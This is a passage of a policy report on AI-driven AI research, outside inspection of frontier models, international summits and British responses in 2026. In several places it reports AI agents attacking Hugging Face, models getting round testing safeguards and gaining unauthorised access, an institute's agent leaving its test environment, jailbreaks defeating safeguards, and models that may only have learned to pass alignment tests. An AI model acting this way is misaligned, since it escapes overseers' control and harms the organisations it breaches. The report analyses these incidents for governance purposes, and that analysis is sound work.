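Few people in the field doubt that AI can help to improve AI. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, describes interviews in which people disagreed about whether these improvements would compound into runaway progress, and how soon. Of the 21 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers, though they could still disagree about what would happen after that.

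The dispute depends largely on two rates. If the first generation of models takes six months to develop, and each generation lets developers do research 25% faster than the last, the second generation takes 4.8 months and the third about 3.8. Ten generations take about 27 months, instead of 60 at a steady pace.

But research may become harder as developers use up the easier ideas. If each generation needs 25% more research than the last, the two effects cancel out and every generation takes six months. If each needs 50% more, development slows even though AI keeps getting better at research. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured either rate well enough to tell which case applies. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for runaway progress.

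Computing power may also limit the process. An agent can propose a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but the company still needs enough chips to run them. OpenAI's staff seem to value chips highly, since the median respondent would have given up only 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents. But better agents might find ways to learn as much from smaller experiments, which need fewer chips. The shortage could therefore delay an acceleration for years or only briefly.

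OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because AI research could hit many bottlenecks. It still aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A government can accept the sceptics' account of 2026 and still prepare for such a system, since better models could make a loop that is too weak today strong enough. AISI's warning about unchecked work would apply even if the loop stayed too weak.

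### What outsiders have been able to examine

Outside assessors have begun to examine models that companies use internally. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered such models for February and March. These assessments cover a period that pre-deployment testing can miss, but a report published two months later is already a little out of date.

Models that do research inside a company may also have fewer restrictions than the ones it sells. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who wrote a paper on the subject with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Gioino (*'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026) that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". The internal model might have more computing power, access to the company's code and weaker monitoring, so an assessment of the public product would miss some of the risk.

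Access alone would not be enough, because researchers don't yet agree on what to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is at an early stage and has no settled way to measure whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. She worries that people are discussing how to audit companies' claims before companies have made any that are precise enough to audit.

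A claim like "Our models are under control" is a serious problem for an inspector, who can't check it unless the company also states what evidence would show that it was wrong. An inspector could at least check a claim like "Claude leads 26% of our research".

### What a government could measure for itself

AISI can already measure many of the relevant skills without any company's research data. In Zero Energy, for example, the two Astra models did original security research. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regarded the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and saw no evidence that progress in cyber capabilities would slow. A model that can plan experiments against a network may also be able to plan them for AI research, although research results are often harder to interpret than those of an attack, where the attacker knows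 when it has reached its target.

AISI could test that ability directly by giving models questions from unpublished AI research and a fixed amount of computing power, then asking experts to judge the results without knowing whether a person or a model produced them. Some questions should have misleading early results, so that a model has to notice the problem and change course. Marking would be slow, but the test would measure the weakness that AISI identified in its letter as slowing progress.

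A government can also watch for acceleration without companies' cooperation by tracking how fast released models improve. Companies can't easily hide a lasting change in the quality of their products, but this method gives a late warning, especially if they keep their strongest models to themselves.

For an earlier warning, the government would need companies to report, at a minimum, when they began using each new model internally, how much computing power its agents used and how much of the agents' work people had checked. It would also need a random sample of the tasks behind any published success rate. OpenAI has argued that companies should have to track and publish indicators of self-improvement. A common definition would be important because Anthropic's "leads" and OpenAI's "on their own" describe different things, so a minister can't compare the two companies' figures.

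OpenAI has also suggested a technical measure. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that the company published the *perplexity* of its base models (models before the later stages of training) over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. If perplexity began to fall faster while the computing power used for training grew at its usual rate, better research methods would be a likely explanation. An outside body would have to choose the test text and keep it secret, since a model that had already seen it would get a misleadingly good score.

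Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has urged Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train future ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. That would be long enough for many automated tests, but not for running an experiment such as Hong's laboratory trial and publishing the results. The period would also have to begin when the company first used the model internally, because by public release the model might already have helped to build its successor.

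Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. The same news report, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, gives a reason to arrange that access carefully. It cites a Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on RAND's security scale and described significant risks from state-backed hackers. Sending research records to several governments would give those hackers more targets. Inspectors who worked on a company's premises, as METR's did at OpenAI, could read the records without taking copies.

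## What reached the international summits

Rules on inspecting AI companies would work better if several countries adopted them together, because a company can move its research abroad and a stolen model can end up anywhere. Since 2023, governments have held four summits at which they could have agreed on such rules. Researchers prepared evidence for each summit, and organisers have sometimes credited that evidence with the outcome. This is hard to verify because governments negotiate in private and few delegates would say publicly that a presentation had changed their mind.

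Dates and wording give some evidence of whether a finding influenced a summit. A finding can't have caused a decision that came before it. If an unusual phrase appears in a technical paper and later in a declaration, somebody involved in the drafting probably knew the paper. A paper published just before a summit is less likely to have affected the declaration, because officials usually settle most of the text before the leaders arrive.

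| Meeting | Main written evidence | Time from publication to opening |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | British discussion paper | About a week |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Interim scientific report | 4 days |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | First full scientific report | 12 days |
| New Delhi, from 16 February 2026 | Second full scientific report | 13 days |
| UN dialogue in Geneva, 6–7 July 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report | 5 days |

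These gaps look too short for the published versions to have had much effect. But governments' nominees on the scientific report's advisory panel saw a draft and could have briefed their negotiators before publication. The UN, the OECD and the EU also had nominees on the panel for the 2026 edition, according to Bengio and colleagues.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Delegates to the first summit could read the discussion paper beforehand. The summit opened with the Taskforce's ten-minute demonstrations on the four risks it had chosen, which ranged from misuse to unpredictable progress. Much more is public about Apollo's simulated stock trader than about the other demonstrations.

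According to *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024), the demonstrations and the discussion paper "led to 2 important outcomes": nine AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and ministers turned the Taskforce into a permanent institute.

The dates rule out most of the second claim. Rishi Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, six days before anyone at Bletchley saw a demonstration, and Hogarth reported the announcement on 30 October. The discussion paper came out the same week as the announcement. Ministers may have read drafts of it, but it is at least as likely that they had already decided to make AI safety a British speciality and that the paper and the institute both resulted from that decision.

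The claim about testing is more plausible, though Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had already promised the Taskforce early access to their models in June. Bletchley added more companies and governments. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), 11 countries joined the agreement to collaborate on safety evaluations. China signed the summit's declaration but did not join this agreement.

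The demonstrations may have helped with this mainly by showing that the Taskforce could test AI systems, rather than through their findings. Hogarth wrote that the government wanted to show it could build the technical ability to test these systems. A company has more reason to share an unreleased model with officials who evidently know how to test one.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The British government published it on 1 November, the day of the demonstrations, so the negotiators must have finished the text before seeing them. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, the same two examples the Taskforce had used in September. It defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, in almost the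 same words the government had used to set the summit's scope. The wording therefore came largely from the host's preparations, and none of it depends on a particular experimental result.

One outcome, the agreement to produce Bengio's scientific report, gave every later summit a common source of evidence but did not oblige anyone to act on it.

### Seoul, May 2024

For the second summit, delegates had the interim scientific report and, for the first time, test results from a government body. In April, AISI had tested publicly available language models on cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomy, and the strength of their safeguards. It found that people could use some of the models to obtain knowledge that could do harm as well as good, though the models performed poorly in other areas. Even basic jailbreaks could defeat their safeguards. AISI did not name the models, so delegates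 could not use the results to press a particular company.

Sixteen companies, including Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if the company could not keep its risks below them. They also agreed to publish their plans before the next summit, in France.

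These commitments are difficult to trace to the evidence. AISI's clearest finding concerned how well safeguards resist jailbreaks. If the institute's results had shaped the commitments, they might have included a standard for this, but they did not. The idea of thresholds also predated the tests. ARC Evals proposed such policies in September 2023, Anthropic adopted one that month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the Seoul summit opened. The summit then spread the practice to other companies.

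The ministers' statement contains better evidence of the Taskforce's early work. It listed "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval among the abilities that could pose severe risks. Eight months earlier, the Taskforce had used the same phrase to describe ARC Evals' speciality. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 in 2023 and found that it could not yet replicate itself. An assessment of risks just beyond the frontier had therefore reached an international text, but only as a concept.

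In May 2024, on the eve of the summit, AISI also warned about the next generation of models. Most concern at the time was about models that gave people dangerous information, much like an uncensored search engine. AISI expected that the next generation might be good enough to power agents, which could help an attacker carry out actions as well as plan them. It wrote that it was uncertain what agents would be able to do by the end of 2025. The warning was useful, and a delegate could have taken it seriously without accepting any particular forecast.

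### Paris and New Delhi

France called the third summit the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment, jobs, the environment and AI in the public interest. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

Britain and the United States had different reasons for refusing to sign the statement. The British government said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Neither government based its refusal on a dispute with the scientific report. Britain's objection fitted a change in its priorities, since three days later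 it renamed AISI and removed bias from the institute's remit.

The Paris summit's date did more for safety than its text. In the week or so before the summit, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published the safety plans they had promised in Seoul. A company can ignore a deadline, but doing so is embarrassing when the other signatories and the press are in the same building. That is a reason to put dates in summit commitments, even when the next host may have other interests.

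India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It focused mainly on development and wider access to AI. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including China and, this time, the United States. However, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. The declaration relied on voluntary measures, which probably made it easier for governments with incompatible views to endorse.

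There is good evidence for the later hosts' concern about access to AI, as there is for concern about dangerous capabilities. The 2026 report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a new UN body, includes an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. It also cites a UN finding that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. India had reason to think these disparities deserved a summit, and many of the countries that attended could not have tested a frontier model even with permission.

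### The network of institutes

The most lasting result of the summits may be cooperation between the testing bodies. In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed an agreement for their institutes to work together on tests, standards and research. Britain added a partnership with Canada in May, which allowed for staff exchanges, and AISI announced an office in San Francisco. Just before the Seoul summit, AISI proposed a wider network that would divide up the work and make it simpler for companies to deal with several governments. Governments backed the idea in Seoul, and the network's ten members, which do not include China or India, first met in San Francisco that November.

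The members have since run joint tests. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and Japan, institutes tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in the other languages than in English. A network suits this kind of testing because one country's institute may not have fluent speakers to write the questions and judge the answers. The UN panel later described the same weakness, adding that a typical AI-assisted scam in East Africa might involve mobile money and a local language, which a test designed in London could easily miss.

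Joint tests also let institutes find differences in how they measure things before a minister compares their results. But most of the work so far has been on methods and on models already available. It has not given every member access to the unreleased models that would be most informative about future risks.

Bilateral agreements can't guarantee that access either. The one between Britain and the United States did not prevent the dispute over Mythos 5.1.

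Since December 2025, the network's name has had "measurement, evaluation and science" in place of "safety". The new name describes the joint exercises quite well, and a government that dislikes the word "safety" can still support better measurement. The change also removes any suggestion that members agree on what to do about the results.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Two members are Chinese and two are American, although the United States voted against the appointments.

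The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, five days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The report's central warning was that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. According to the United Nations, more than 30 panel members were due to attend the Dialogue, so delegates could question them directly.

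Much of the evidence came from published test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel also cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, task length would grow to between about 3.3 and eight times its starting value in a year, which is a wide range for planning.

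The panel required its members to agree only broadly, without endorsing every point. This let 40 people from very different fields finish a report in time for Geneva. It also hid their disagreements, which a delegate might have found more useful than another statement of general concern.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raised this objection and several others in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They pointed out that the panel worked to a political calendar it did not control. The panel had criticised the practice of developers assessing their own models, yet had relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. It had also given more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risks than to the harms of existing systems, without explaining why. Tucker and colleagues noted that these priorities resembled the research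 interests of some prominent members.

The critics stressed that none of this proved the panel had been captured by anyone's interests. They proposed that the panel publish its method for choosing subjects, set out minority views, and make members declare their interests. These remedies are sensible and would take fairly little effort. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, disclosed that she had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

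The panel's second publication, a brief on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, was faster and more specific. It came out on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief and said that the panel's findings needed no UN approval. Tucker and colleagues had also asked in July whether governments could filter the results, and this answered their question.

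In that announcement, Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The British discussion paper of 2023 had listed only the first two. The third matters for policy because a government can regulate the environment, for instance by requiring better isolation of test machines, before anyone knows how to give models reliable goals.

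The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. It covered events from May to July. METR had looked mostly at one week in July, so the panel must have relied largely on the companies for the earlier events. The report described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt, but it made no recommendations and gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

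Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the brief treated the incident mainly as a failure of the model's alignment when it was a failure of corporate oversight. They worried that this would lead governments to look for technical fixes and neglect ordinary legal liability. The panel's announcement did describe neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but it called the agents' goals the graver concern, and a minister with time for only one message would probably have remembered that one. Liability would help under either explanation, because it gives a company a reason to fix both its networks and its training.

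### The leaders' call of September 2026

On the day the panel published its brief, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a short joint statement. As published in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), it had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Most were presidents or prime ministers, and a few were foreign ministers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the number of countries had reached 21 by the next day.

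The signatories called for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

As evidence, they wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that leading scientists and executives were warning about the pace of development. They did not name a report, an institute or a company, but the events are easy to recognise. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the calls for slower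 development that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had made just days before.

The UN panel's brief came out on the same day as the statement, so it can't have prompted the statement unless some of the drafters saw it early. The panel's July report is a more plausible influence. There, the panel observed that developers set their own risk thresholds, with no standard tests or outside verification, and the leaders' proposed institution would address these problems. But thresholds had been discussed internationally since Seoul, so the drafters did not need the panel to suggest them.

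The statement is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the statement does not create an agency or specify which thresholds would trigger action, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. None of the four countries that had hosted a summit signed at the launch, and only five of the testing network's ten members did. By November, Britain was pursuing its own agreement through the G20.

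The countries that signed would have little power to enforce such rules alone, because most of the companies concerned are American or Chinese. The European Union is a partial exception because it can restrict access to a large market. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the proposals "excellent first steps" but wanted binding oversight. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) also urged investment in ways to verify how countries use AI hardware, so that the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a future deal.

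### Evidence or the host's priorities?

The summits allow a rough comparison between the influence of evidence and that of hosts, because the same chair led the scientific report throughout while the host changed. Later summits moved towards investment, inclusion and access, as their hosts had wanted. If evidence had decided the agenda, they should have paid more attention to misuse and loss of control, since the evidence for both had become stronger. By February 2026, Bengio's team could cite real cyber-attacks that used AI, whereas the drafters in 2023 had mostly relied on predictions of them.

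The host also strongly influences which evidence delegates see. Britain commissioned the demonstrations, chose their four subjects and published a paper that supported its existing view. A host worried about jobs could have used the same morning for equally honest demonstrations of software replacing clerks, and delegates would have left Bletchley with a different impression of AI.

However, the hosts' priorities are only part of the explanation. Finland and Norway had as much reason to want international oversight in 2025 as in 2026, and no host asked them for a statement. The obvious change in between was that AI agents had attacked real organisations. The attacks probably influenced the leaders more than reports and test results had over two years, perhaps because a prime minister can understand an attack without first accepting a forecast.

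The heads of leading AI companies had also endorsed a slower pace that month, which made it much safer politically for a government to ask for controls. Fewer leaders might have signed if the companies had been insisting that all was well when the incidents occurred. The absence of the United States and China suggests that the countries with the most to lose from controls either needed stronger evidence than the others or were not basing their decision on evidence.

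Governments could make it easier to tell whether scientific briefings influenced a summit declaration by publishing its drafts, along with the dates of any briefings, a year or so after the summit. A paragraph on biological weapons that first appeared the day after a briefing on them would be fairly good evidence of influence. If the paragraph was already in the host's first draft, the briefing could have done little more than help to defend it.

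## What reached ministers and national policy

A finding can reach policy more directly within one government than through a summit, because the testers and the ministers work for the same state. But well-informed ministers can still do nothing, or present old decisions as a response to new evidence. Two of AISI's findings came out on 30 November and 1 December 2026, and the public record shows fairly well which policies were new.

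### How a finding gets to a minister

Private briefings are probably the most common way for assessments to reach ministers, and the hardest to study. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham formed his view of self-improving AI from conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. Outsiders can't check how confident the briefers were or what they left out.

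An adviser who works at both AISI and Number 10 is a faster route to ministers. In August 2025 Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) said that she would split her time between Number 10 and AISI, and report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. She still held both posts in May 2026, when she said that how fast the technology moves compared with governments kept her up at night (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)).

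Leung's double role can save weeks of paperwork, but a prime minister also needs someone who can tell him when AISI is wrong, and its chief technology officer is badly placed to do that. When AISI published its first Trends Report, the press release quoted Leung in both capacities, praising her own organisation's work as the "most robust public evidence from a government body so far" (DSIT).

The United States has a similar case with a sharper conflict of interest. Paul Christiano, who advised Britain's Taskforce in 2023, was head of safety at the American testing centre from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that governs safety and security at OpenAI, whose models the centre tests. The conflict doesn't seem to have made him lenient. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*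 (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argued that the industry should probably slow down now.

Security officials have been involved in British AI risk assessment since 2023, when they joined the Taskforce's advisory board. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, now reviews some of AISI's test designs and publishes advice alongside the results. It can do this without waiting for a minister or a new law.

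AI companies also have direct access to ministers. According to The Star, AISI grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If a prime minister checks AISI's warning about self-improvement with those companies, the answer will come partly from the people who supplied AISI's data, so agreement between the companies and AISI is weaker confirmation than it looks.

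Published letters and reports are slower than private briefings, but they let people who may not know about those briefings put pressure on ministers. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Onwurah, a committee chair, asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient or whether it was considering statutory requirements.

### The letter of 29 November

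In the last week of November, a cyber-attack forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline. On Saturday 28 November, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace worried them and what governments should do.

AISI's letter on AI that builds AI is dated the next day, a Sunday. On Monday, Burnham quoted it to the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair other Commons committees, and AISI published it that afternoon at his request. The timing suggests that AISI knew he would use it at the hearing. The prime minister arranged for the warning to be published, so officials did not have to force it on a reluctant government, though that doesn't make the letter less accurate.

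Burnham quoted the evidence fairly, keeping AISI's statement that it was "highly uncertain". But his own words left much less room for doubt than the passage he had read out. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes him saying "We're at the tipping point".

He then set out four guardrails for an international agreement:

- People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
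- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example through science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first three address problems that AISI raised. The fourth is partly about benefits, and it may help attract countries that care more about access to AI than about losing control of it.

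Burnham wants the G20 to agree these principles as a "Manchester Compact" at its Manchester summit, which is on 27 and 28 November 2027 according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. He also created and chairs a Cabinet committee on AI. The committee has to promote AI's opportunities as well as manage its risks, so its creation doesn't show which the government will prioritise when they conflict.

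### How much of the response was new

Much of what Number 10 announced with the letter was already government policy.

| Announced on 30 November | Earlier decision | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| AI at the top of the G20 agenda | UN speech, 22 September | The compact's name and the four guardrails |
| Work on international standards | AISI post, 12 October | A promise to publish details before the G20 met in Miami |
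| AISI's help for other countries | Agreements with Australia (May) and Canada (October) | A general offer |
| £500 million for testing and cyber defence | Budget, 28 October | Nothing |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Already in Parliament by April | A promised review of whether to cover government services |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Promised in April | A date, 9 December |
| Cabinet committee on AI | None | The committee |
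| Review of every department's cyber defences | None | The review, after the DWP attack |

The plan for the G20 was more than two months old. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports that Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency and seek common global principles and standards. He referred then to warnings from the previous few weeks. The letter had not yet been written, so the incidents at AISI and OpenAI and the AI executives' calls for a slower pace are better explanations for the plan.

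Ministers had also decided to legislate on loss of control before they received the letter. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced amendments to the cyber bill that would cover "loss-of-control" risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* adds that AISI and the NCSC would help develop ways to contain AI agents that got out of control. The attack on the DWP is a better explanation than the letter for the separate November amendment on government services.

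The letter's clearest effect was a change in emphasis. In September, Burnham spoke about transparency, access and preparedness. By the end of November, human control came first and self-improving AI was the main reason for urgency. AISI may have been making the same argument in private for weeks, so the published letter could be a late sign of AISI's influence rather than the cause of the change.

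The compact will also need countries that AISI's evidence has not persuaded. Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing loss of control but needs the United States and China on board. Britain may settle for less. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the government wants to use its presidency to build a "coalition of the willing", and that Burnham planned to outline his ideas at the December meeting in Florida. If the United States and China stayed out, the coalition would lack the countries where most frontier developers are based, as did the leaders' call of September, which Britain did not sign.

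### Zero Energy and the NCSC's advice

On 1 December, the day after the hearing, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, published advice the same day. His colleagues had helped review the network's design, so the NCSC already knew the test when it had to explain what the result meant.

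Haigh also assessed the risk to real companies, which AISI could not do from its test of one artificial network. Drawing on the NCSC's experience of how real organisations protect their networks, he judged it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks on their own (Help Net Security). Most evaluations do not link test results to harm in this way. However, his judgement rests on private knowledge, and "some share" could mean 2% of networks or 40%.

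Haigh advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to disconnect systems that didn't need internet access. He said an organisation that couldn't patch or monitor an internet-facing system should replace it or take it offline, and until then assume that attackers might already be inside. He added that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. He expected open models with similar abilities during 2027, which would give organisations roughly a year at most to prepare.

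Haigh acknowledged in his post that almost none of the practical advice was new (Infosecurity Magazine). The NCSC had already issued "five urgent steps" on frontier AI, and *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, from the NI Cyber Security Centre, passed them on to organisations in Northern Ireland. In April, after AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, ministers had sent an open letter to business leaders. The head of the NCSC published his own letter in the Financial Times at the same time, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The ministers' letter recommended the same precautions against AI as against ordinary attacks, according to the UK government.

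The December advice differed from earlier advice in its urgency and its cut-off date for old risk analyses. A finance director who has postponed replacing an old system may find "your 2025 assessment is out of date" harder to ignore than another reminder about passwords. But the advice created no new duty, and the organisations with the worst security are probably the least likely to read it.

Haigh was asking for weaknesses to be fixed within hours, which is demanding even for the government. In October Narayan said that a central monitoring service had cut the time it took to fix identified weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. A small company without such a service will struggle even more.

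AISI's findings have also changed how the government defends its own systems. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* cites AISI's evaluations of Mythos and GPT-5.5 in describing a trial of frontier models for public-sector cyber defence. The NCSC and the science department ran the trial. In a series of internal events, officials used such models to find more than 400 software flaws in public-sector systems, which staff then fixed. Ministers decided in October to expand this work. AISI's findings about attackers led fairly directly to useful defensive work, perhaps because that work required no agreement from any company or foreign government.

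### The money

The government announced its largest concrete commitment to AISI on 24 October, five weeks before the letter. It promised the institute an additional £120 million, and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab that would use AI to detect and track biological threats. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports both sums as part of the package for the Budget on 28 October. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

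The £500 million that Number 10 cited in November covers frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It presumably includes AISI's £120 million, so adding the two figures would probably count that money twice.

AISI's budget is about eight times the American centre's, so roughly $80 million (£60 million) a year. An extra £120 million would double that budget if spread over two years, or raise it by half if spread over four.

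Either would be generous for this field but small compared with the budgets of other safety regulators. In May 2024, 25 AI scientists and governance experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, urged governments to give expert oversight bodies far more funding. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) compares the American institute's budget at the time, $10 million, with the US Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. Two and a half years later, the American centre's budget was still about $10 million.

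### Standards that nobody has to follow

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is also trying to influence developers by writing down good practice. In a post on 12 October, it described the technical practices it considered most urgent for companies building frontier models. It said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", but hoped the practices could later inform formal technical standards. Seven weeks later, Number 10 promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 met in Miami.

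In July 2026 the network of testing bodies completed its first guidance on evaluating models. Britain and Canada agreed in October to develop compatible security standards and identify priorities for common international standards, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Under an agreement signed in May, AISI shares research and evaluation methods with its Australian counterpart (DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*).

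A voluntary standard can gain force later if an insurer requires it or a government refuses to buy from companies that don't meet it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and that Britain's accreditation service then certify the firms that meet them. AISI would then influence the market without inspecting companies itself.

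The risk is that companies agree only to what they already do. On 4 December, King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies present. One principle is that developers and the organisations that deploy AI "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Almost any company could claim to follow it. AISI's standards would need to be precise enough for an outside tester to tell whether a company had met them, for example by setting a deadline for reporting serious incidents to the government.

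### The American and European routes

On 16 October 2026 the US testing centre, now called CAISSI, published ten voluntary practices for developers on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It issued them jointly with the National Security Agency and the country's civilian cybersecurity agency. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices drew partly on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests of frontier models.

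As in Britain, the decision to write the guidelines came before the events that made it look urgent. The White House's AI Action Plan had recommended work on incident response in July 2025, and NIST had held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, two months before agents attacked Hugging Face. CAISSI's tests seem to have influenced what the guidelines contain rather than the decision to write them.

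National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. The rules can be explicit or implicit. If an agent attacks someone because a hacker tricked it, the attack does not count, since the hacker instructed it.

AISI's incident in July appears to qualify because staying within the test was an implicit rule, even though AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone. Governments could use this definition to compare incidents across companies, but they would still need the companies to report those incidents.

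Under the EU's AI Act, a risk assessment can lead to an order against a developer. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a risk. If the Office's evaluation of a model raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the European Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, or have the model withdrawn. A developer that refuses faces the same fines as one that denies access.

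The power to impose those fines is only a few months old, so there is little experience of how it works, but the need for a substantiated concern already limits its use. A company can challenge the Commission's decisions in court, where a test result on a model the company sells would be fairly strong evidence. A judgement that capabilities "could" outpace oversight, from a body that calls itself highly uncertain, would be much weaker evidence. Binding powers are therefore better suited to harms that testers can demonstrate than to harms just beyond the frontier, for which a government may have to rely on warnings.

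### Should AISI have legal powers?

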